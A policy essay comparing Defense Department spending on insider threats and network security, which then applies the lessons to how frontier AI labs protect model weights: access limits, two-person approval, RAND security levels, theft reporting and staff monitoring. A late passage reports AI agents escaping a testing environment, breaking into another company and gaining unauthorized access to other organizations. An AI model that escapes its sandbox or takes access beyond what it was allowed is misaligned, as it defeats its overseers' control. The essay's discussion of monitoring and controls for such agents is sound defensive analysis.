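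Legal authority can't be the whole explanation, because Congress and presidents create new powers, often after a scandal. The 2010 leak led to an order that gave officials new duties, which they later extended to contractors through the clearance system. The use of that system helps explain why the rules cover some companies and not others.

### The nearest thing to an official comparison

Official documents usually list the two threats without weighing them. DoD IG's *Inspector General's Summary of Management and Performance Challenges for FY 2015* lists cybersecurity and insider threats separately among eight challenges. GAO's 2026 review of industrial security named seven threats to the defense industry, including cyberattacks and insiders, but didn't rank them.

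The report on "Deliver Uncompromised" from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, comes closest to a comparison. Nissen and colleagues describe four ways to attack the defense industry: through the supply chain, computer-controlled physical systems, ordinary information technology, and people. They write that most operations combine several of these, and that treating information technology as the main route gives adversaries more freedom to use the other three.

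But their summary doesn't estimate the damage done through each route or the money spent guarding it. They complain that measuring risk gets too few resources, and that no single organization in the department has lead responsibility for threats to its contractors. Without a lead organization, nobody has both the information and the authority to move money between network security and insider threat work.

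One proposal was for an independent body to score contractors' security, much as Moody's rates borrowers. CMMC, which the Defense Department announced in 2019, also uses independent assessors, but they mainly check information security. The department could require outside scoring under its existing contract powers, but it would have needed new powers to watch for hostile insiders at uncleared companies.

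None of these documents compares losses to insiders with losses to hackers and uses the result to divide a budget. A classified comparison may exist. Congress or the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, may have published one that these documents don't cite.

### Why spending shouldn't simply match losses

Each dollar should go where it prevents the most further loss, which may not be where losses are largest. Even perfect loss figures therefore wouldn't be enough to decide how to divide the money.

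Suppose that without protection the defense industry would lose 100 a year to intrusions and 40 to insiders, in any unit of money. The department has 20 to spend, with *x* going to network security and *y* to insider threat programs. The losses that remain are:

100e^(−0.3x) + 40e^(−0.1y), where x + y = 20

The rates, 0.3 for networks and 0.1 for insiders, describe how quickly spending reduces losses. The first unit spent on networks prevents a loss of about 26, while the first unit spent on insiders prevents about 4. Each further unit helps less, because the cheapest and most useful measures come first. The tenth unit prevents about 1.7 on networks and about 1.5 on insiders.

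The best split is the point at which a little more spending would prevent the same loss on either side:

30e^(−0.3x) = 4e^(−0.1y)

Replacing y with 20 − x and taking logarithms gives:

x = (ln 7.5 + 2) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 10.04

The department should therefore spend about 10 each on networks and insiders, although insiders cause only 29 percent of the unprotected losses. That split leaves total losses of 19.7, compared with 24.0 if the money were divided in proportion to the losses, with 14.3 for networks and 5.7 for insiders.

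The answer changes with the rates.

| Network rate | Insider rate | Spend on networks | Spend on insiders | Losses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 46.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 12.6 | 7.4 | 36.8 |

If network spending becomes twice as effective, networks should get less money, because a smaller sum removes most of the loss. Insider programs should get less than 10 if spending on them is very effective, because they don't need as much, or if it barely works, because the money does more good elsewhere.

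The best split also depends on the size of the budget. At the original rates, the department should spend the first 6.7 units entirely on network security and three-quarters of each additional unit on insider threats. A department that spends only on network security at first and turns to insider threats later may therefore be dividing its budget correctly.

Nobody has published the actual rates, and the choices overlap more in practice than in the example. If the missile company blocks unapproved portable drives, it makes theft harder for both a dishonest engineer and a hacker who relies on an infected drive.

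### The 37 percent ceiling

The example takes the budget as given. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much one company should spend to protect one set of information. The company's expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the damage. The company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

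Suppose a company's expected loss is $200,000. Under one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, with a productivity figure they use as an illustration, the company should spend $41,421, or about 21 percent of that loss. This reduces the expected loss to $141,421. Each dollar up to that amount prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. The company accepts the remaining risk because further spending would cost more than the losses it prevented.

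Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes how the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the result to many more formulas. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still recommends the result to executives as a budgeting guide.

Applied to the official estimate of $4.0 billion a year for CMMC, the ceiling gives:

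$4.0 billion ÷ 0.368 ≈ $10.9 billion

By this rule, CMMC's cost of $4.0 billion a year is justified only if the losses at stake exceed about $11 billion a year. The 2020 version, at $6.5 billion, would have needed almost $18 billion. Even with losses above those levels, either version could still cost too much, because 37 percent is a maximum. With the formula in the $200,000 example, the maximum is 25 percent, which would raise the threshold for the $4.0 billion version to $16 billion.

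The relevant losses are also smaller than the total losses to hacking. Most of the $4.0 billion pays for checking security that contracts already require, so the losses that count are those that would still occur if companies kept assessing their own compliance.

The model fits a national program poorly, and Gordon and Loeb wrote that they did not intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume a company cares only about its average loss, so it would treat a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $10 million. A government might reasonably pay much more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of losing a war.

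They also assume that a company can buy protection in small amounts, with no fixed cost. If the only lock that works costs $90 and removes an expected loss of $100, the owner should buy it, even though it costs 90 percent of the loss. A CMMC assessment is a large purchase of this kind, since the machine shop can't buy a tenth of one.

The model covers one company facing one threat. If three companies hold the same fin drawing, securing one achieves little when a thief can steal it from another. Most of the harm from a copied missile falls on the country, so a company that applied the 37 percent rule to its own losses would spend far too little on security.

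So the $11 billion is a rough check at best, but it could still be useful to ask the department whether it thinks CMMC protects against losses that large.

Another of Gordon and Loeb's results may be more helpful. The most vulnerable information isn't always the best place to spend, because it can cost too much to protect. In one of their examples, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. If the machine shop's network is too expensive to secure, the missile company could keep the drawing on its own server and let the shop see only what it needs for the current job. Nissen and colleagues similarly recommended sharing design information less widely and only for as long as necessary.

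### Whether insiders or networks got too little

The strongest argument that too little was spent on insider threats is based on access. An engineer with a clearance can open radar data that an outside hacker usually can't reach, and the agency that inspects the engineer's company carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections. If years of network rules have already produced the easiest gains in network security, the next dollar might do more good if spent on insider threats, as it does in the example once the first 6.7 is spent.

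The counterargument is that insiders look neglected only if one leaves out personnel vetting, which costs more than $1 billion a year for government employees and contractors combined and exists largely to keep untrustworthy people away from secrets. There is also very little published evidence that insider threat programs catch people. If the rate at which they do is closer to 0.02 than 0.1, more money would achieve little.

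This is a good reply for cleared companies, but it doesn't apply to the machine shop, where the government vets nobody. The first few measures there, such as naming someone to receive warnings, would cost little and might well be more useful than another layer of monitoring at the missile company.

The case that network security was underfunded rests on the enormous thefts of unclassified data from contractors. The department gave companies 110 requirements but no subsidy, and for years it checked very few companies. Nissen and colleagues wrote that contractors hesitated to include better security in their bids because a higher price could lose them the work, and objected that warning only cleared companies about threats would leave most of the industry uninformed. The department has now suspended the outside assessments that might have kept companies with poor security from underbidding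 more careful competitors.

Companies may already spend more on network security than anyone has counted, since the $4.0 billion estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. If so, networks may need better verification more than they need more money. But weak verification can hide underspending. If the shop's owner reports a good score without buying the encryption, the department will believe the shop has paid for protection it doesn't have. Large contractors may be spending plenty while their small suppliers spend too little on protection against both hackers and insiders.

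## What a frontier AI lab could borrow

A frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, can avoid one of the Defense Department's problems from the start, because its chief executive has the information and the authority to move money between network security and insider threat work. A lab also has fewer things to guard. Its most valuable secret is a few very large files that belong to one company, while copies of the fin drawing might be on the servers of the missile company, the machine shop and several rival bidders.

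In other ways the lab is worse off. The missile company can keep its radar data on computers with no link to the internet. A lab earns money by letting customers use its model over the internet, so it has to put the weights on machines that answer outside requests. Many of those machines belong to cloud companies. A hacker with an engineer's password may reach the same file by the same route as the engineer.

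Most people at a lab also work outside the clearance system. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed in May to put AI on the department's classified networks. The staff who work on those networks will need clearances, but a researcher who trains the next model generally won't. That researcher is in the same position as the machinist at the shop with respect to government vetting.

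### Why the size of the files helps

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the lab stores each one in two bytes, so a full copy takes up two terabytes. If the lab lets only one megabyte a second leave the computers that hold the weights, a thief who copies them over the network needs:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

A thief who first compresses the files to a quarter of their size still needs almost six days to copy them out, which gives the lab time to notice. The limit works equally well against foreign hackers and the lab's own employees.

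It doesn't protect smaller secrets. At 100 kilobytes a page, someone could send out 2,000 pages of notes on how the lab trains its models in a little over three minutes. It also doesn't stop a data center technician who can plug in a two-terabyte drive from copying files and carrying the drive out in a pocket.

### What labs have published about their security

When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 standard in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to model weights, company computers ran only approved software, and the network limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

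Under Anthropic's policy from the same month, the standard did not cover state programs that specifically target the company, employees whom a state has compromised, or "sophisticated insiders," meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can ask for more access. Those employees have the easiest route to the weights. The two-person rule still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic didn't promise that it would stop them. Labs revise these policies often, so the exclusions may have narrowed since.

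OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for limits on access and independent security audits, among other controls, once a model reaches a high level of capability. That July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was keeping some of its technology on offline computers, controlling entry to rooms with fingerprint scans, and blocking internet connections unless someone had approved them. A year earlier, it had reported that OpenAI and Google were vetting staff more strictly for fear of Chinese espionage. Outsiders cannot judge from any of this how well the controls work.

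Access limits may be the cheapest protection a lab has. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of everyone else.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

The second column applies if one person can copy the weights alone, and the third if copying them takes two people. Cutting the list from 1,000 people to 100 and adding a two-person rule reduces the risk from 63 percent to less than half of one percent. The true figures would be higher, because a foreign agency might recruit two friends, a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it, and a hacker who steals two passwords doesn't need anyone to be dishonest. Still, the lab gets most of this benefit without knowing about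 anyone's debts or travel.

### RAND's five levels and what followed

Many labs and officials discuss security in terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing or blackmailing staff and getting a spy hired. It also defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

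| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

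These levels are a better guide for a lab than the levels of CMMC, because they are based on who might attempt a theft. A CMMC score shows the department how many requirements a company meets, but not who could still get in. The levels awkwardly place insiders at Level 3, alongside criminals. An engineer acting alone may belong there, but an engineer recruited by a state agency has that agency's money and training, and is part of a Level 4 or Level 5 attack.

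Google DeepMind adopted the scale in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It recommended security roughly equal to RAND's Level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and Level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It also pointed out that one lab's security is worth much less if others don't match it. This is the same problem as with the fin drawing, since a thief can steal a model of similar strength from whichever lab guards it worst.

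U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department buys. The framework has to cover insider threats, tampering and theft, and the law explicitly includes model weights in what contractors must protect. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government's own computers for intelligence, weapons and classified work. The department must then write the requirements into its contracts.

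The law also requires the department to build the framework as an extension of existing programs, including CMMC, whose second phase the department suspended in July 2026. Any AI requirements the department adds now will rest largely on companies' self-assessments.

Progress has been slow. The law requires a status report to Congress by June 16, 2026, but sets no deadline for the framework itself (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC For AI?*, 2026). In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (*The NDAA*, 2026) still treated the framework as something to watch for. They contrasted the law, which requires the department to weigh security against how much it would slow AI down, with a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins." The department has already dropped outside assessments to help its suppliers grow, so it will probably favor speed here too.

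Better implementation wouldn't fix a larger gap in Section 1513, which covers only AI that the department acquires. A lab may not have sold its strongest model to anybody, and a lab with no defense contract isn't covered at all. Vincent reports that Anthropic was missing from the May agreements after a dispute with the department over how the military could use its models. A lab with a large commercial business can turn down defense work, which the machine shop may need to survive.

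The same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by other states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). MeriTalk reported that a more detailed Senate bill on such guidance would cover personnel vetting, access controls and counterintelligence. The guidance may be more useful to labs than the contract rules, since any lab can read it.

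### Linwei Ding and the leaked Mistral model

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The files described the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains its models. They weren't model weights, so a limit on very large transfers would not have caught him. A rule against uploading to outside cloud services might also have missed him, because the account was on Google's own service.

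The 2024 indictment describes warning signs scattered across the company. Ding pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which made the copying harder to detect. He traveled to China while a startup there was recruiting him, and later founded his own company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. Google began investigating only in December 2023, about 19 months after the thefts began, after he uploaded more files. The network team could have seen the uploads, and the facilities team had the badge records. A team that saw both might well have asked questions sooner.

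In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret counts. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October. The sanctions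 cover five Chinese entities, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

Chenguang Gong, the sensor engineer, received 46 months for a theft of similar size, so a lab shouldn't rely on the courts for much deterrence. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." Even so, the theft went unnoticed for more than a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies, which is worrying because a more capable thief could be harder to catch.

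The second case did involve weights. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model online, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The model wasn't Mistral's best, so the loss was probably small. But vetting or monitoring Mistral's own staff could not have prevented the leak, because the insider worked for the customer.

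### Judging the defense measures

| Defense measure | Use at a lab | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official with access to personnel and security records | As it stands | None needed |
| Central analysis team | With changes | Fewer kinds of records |
| Reports about colleagues' behavior | With changes | They stay inside the company unless it suspects a crime |
| User activity monitoring | With changes | Full monitoring only where the weights are |
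| 72-hour report | With changes | The clock starts at reasonable suspicion |
| Shared malware samples | With changes | A neutral body shares samples and methods among labs |
| Scored standard | Unsuitable | Keep only the rule that serious gaps can't wait |
| Outside assessment | With changes | Assessors try to steal a decoy |
| Duties passed to suppliers | With changes | Negotiated terms, and fuller reports than the defense clause requires |

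A lab could immediately appoint a senior official to run its insider threat program. The Department of Energy's troubles show that this person needs to be in charge of both the program and the analysts, and to have a right to the computer logs, which at a lab include the records of the training clusters and of any cloud host. The official shouldn't also administer the systems, since administrators are among the people the program has to watch.

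The analysis team is the measure that best fits Ding's case. A lab's team can work with a short list of records: access to weights and code, transfers of data, badge entries, outside jobs, travel with company devices, and notices of resignation. Government teams may see credit reports, mental health records and discrimination complaints, but these would do little to help a lab find out who is copying files, and collecting them would give staff a good reason to distrust the team.

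Cleared contractors must report adverse information about their employees to the government. A lab should not copy that duty, because the government uses the reports to decide on clearances, which most lab staff don't have. Reports within the company are more useful, provided the lab asks for the right information. Most engineers would agree to report a colleague who asks for access their project doesn't need, but asking them to report a colleague's money trouble would make them informers. Some of Jack Teixeira's coworkers held back part of what they had seen, so a lab also has to make reporting feel minor. It would help if a report led to a quick check of the account, with no mark on anyone's record if the explanation is innocent.

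A lab could reasonably log keystrokes and capture screens, as agencies do, on the few machines from which staff can reach unprotected weights. Extending this to every laptop would cost far more, produce more alerts than analysts could handle, and record many private messages. Most research doesn't require direct access to the best model's weights, so a lab can keep the number of monitored machines small by giving most staff tools that run the model without letting them copy it.

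### Reporting a theft

In October Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to extend the defense clause's reporting deadline to AI. Under their bill, Vincent writes, companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to report the theft of model weights to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights, and certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the department was still accurate. Certifying every 90 days is a clear improvement on CMMC's yearly affirmation.

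The word "discovery" weakens that plan, as it does the defense clause, because a company can delay its report until an internal review confirms the theft. An earlier Gillibrand bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), is better on this point because its list of incidents includes "credible evidence" of an attempt to steal weights. Without waiting for either bill, a lab could promise to tell the government within 72 hours of first having good reason to suspect a theft, and to send the details later.

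State law requires less. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and a theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. By then, a report is of little use in stopping the stolen copy from spreading.

Sharing malware and methods of attack among labs is difficult. The department's Cyber Crime Center can easily hide one company's name among about 1,300 members, but if five labs share warnings, the other four can often guess who was hit. Antitrust law is another worry, since labs that coordinate their defenses are making agreements with competitors. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) announced a bill in July that would protect companies sharing threat information in good faith. The older law on sharing information about cyber threats expired in January, and Congress was considering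 in April whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the meantime, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, can exchange information about threats under an agreement they signed in 2025.

### Scores, assessors and cloud hosts

A lab's score on the 110 requirements for CUI would be a poor measure of whether anyone can steal its weights. Meeting the requirements wouldn't hurt a lab, and most labs probably meet nearly all of them. But they don't require two people to approve a copy of a two-terabyte file, or set a limit on how fast such a file can leave, so a lab could score 110 without either protection. The rule worth borrowing is that some gaps can't wait, however good the rest of the score. If one employee can copy the weights alone, the lab should close that gap before it trains a stronger model.

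Outside assessment failed to get going in the defense industry largely because there were too few assessors for so many companies. Ten AI labs, each assessed once a year, would need only ten assessments a year. The assessors could then try to steal a decoy file from each lab, a test no C3PAO has time for. The lab would make the decoy the same size as the real weights and put it behind the same protections.

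RAND's security levels can set the budget for such a test. If a lab claims Level 3 security, ten professionals with several months and $1 million should fail to break in, and the lab can hire such a team to check. A company that builds data centers can also afford the $10 million of a Level 4 attack, although hired testers can't break the law as a foreign agency would. No private company could buy a test of Level 5. Somebody other than the lab should choose the testers, because otherwise the lab would have the same conflict of interest as a contractor that picks its own assessor.

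An AI lab has less power over its suppliers than a large defense contractor does. The missile company is much larger than the machine shop and can dictate terms. A lab rents computers from companies that may be many times its size, compete with it in AI and own part of it, so it can't simply hand them a standard clause. It can still bargain before it signs, encrypt the weights so that the host's staff can't read them in storage, and place its models only with hosts that accept its terms. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how a model would meet its security standard even on a partner's computers.

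The lab should ask for more than the report number that the missile company would get from the machine shop. It needs to know within hours whether an intruder reached its weights, so it can cut the connection. The Mistral leak suggests applying the same terms to customers who receive copies of the files. Giving those customers access over the internet and keeping the files on the lab's own servers would be simpler.

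### Monitoring people who hold no clearance

Clearance holders agree in writing to monitoring and investigation. A lab can ask for something similar in its employment contracts, but it has less power than the government and more legal limits. New York requires employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring, and California lets employees of large companies ask what personal data their employer holds. Federal law requires employers to get written permission before buying a background report, and it restricts what they can ask about health. Privacy rules are stricter in Europe, where a lab may have to show that its monitoring is proportionate.

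Nationality is the most difficult point. Banks has linked the October proposal to concerns about Chinese nationals in American labs, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Those concerns might apply to many people. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, though a degree is only a rough guide to citizenship. Clearances are for US citizens, with narrow exceptions, so a lab that required one for access to weights would shut out many of the people who build the model.

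Chinese security agencies can pressure a researcher through parents who still live in China, and a lab should not ignore that risk. But American law generally bars employers from treating people differently because of their national origin, and a rule based on citizenship would also miss insiders like Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who were born in the United States. People who expect suspicion are less likely to tell the lab when an official from their home country starts asking about their work, which is when the lab most needs to know. It makes more sense to base controls on what a person can access, apply them to everyone in the same role, and offer confidential help to anyone under pressure.

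Representative Ronny Jackson offered an amendment in June that takes a similar approach. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the department write voluntary guidance for AI contractors, with measures that depend on how sensitive a person's access is. It expressly leaves companies free to ignore the guidance. Voluntary guidance is a weak way to secure anything, but it suits vetting better than it suits encryption, because the right amount of vetting depends on state law and on what a company's staff will accept.

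Labs also have whistleblowers who think the product itself is dangerous, which missile companies rarely have. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but even with legal protection, they may not speak up if the insider threat team can read everything they write. Labs should keep safety complaints in a system that the team can't open, and someone outside the team should decide on any exceptions.

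Some of a lab's insiders are now AI agents, which write code, run experiments and log in to internal systems with much the same access as staff. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic later warned that its own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. Personnel records and awareness courses don't help with agents, but access limits, full monitoring and two-person approval do, so long as one agent can't approve another's request. The privacy objections to monitoring staff don't apply to agents, so a lab can record everything they do. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would create standards for inventories of agents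 and tamper-proof logs of their actions. Gillibrand's June bill would make a model's attempt to take its own weights a reportable incident.

### One team or two

The Defense Department has some reason to keep its two sets of rules apart, since they cover different companies and rest on different legal powers. Neither reason applies inside a lab. The same attackers want the same file whether they use an insider or break into the network, and the best protections (few people with access, two approvals, limits on how fast data can leave) work against both. If an engineer's account copies something odd at three in the morning, a single team can check the badge records and network logs together, while two separate teams may each assume that the other is dealing with it.

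With a single budget, a lab can also use its decoy file to estimate roughly how quickly spending reduces each kind of loss, which the department never could. The right split in the earlier allocation example depended on those rates, and nobody had measured them. The lab gives one group of testers no access, a second group an ordinary engineer's account, and a third an administrator's account. If the first group fails and the second steals the file within a week, the next dollar should go to insider controls. The results would be crude, and testers don't behave quite like spies, but the lab would still have better evidence than the department had for any of its decisions.

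There are also decent arguments for keeping the insider threat program separate from network security. Hackers attack every day and traitors appear once in several years, so a single manager under pressure will tend to put all their resources into the attack in progress. Investigating colleagues takes different skills from securing a network and requires ready access to lawyers. The strongest argument is that security engineers have the widest access in the company, and nobody would be watching them if they also ran the insider threat program.

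These objections justify dividing some of the work inside one department, with a minimum budget for insider threat work that nobody can divert during a crisis, but they don't justify two departments with separate chiefs. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected security to take up roughly 5 to 10 percent of its staff, which is enough people for a small investigations group with its own locked records. That group could report to the same senior official as the network engineers, while an auditor who answers to the board checks what both groups and the official have been looking at.
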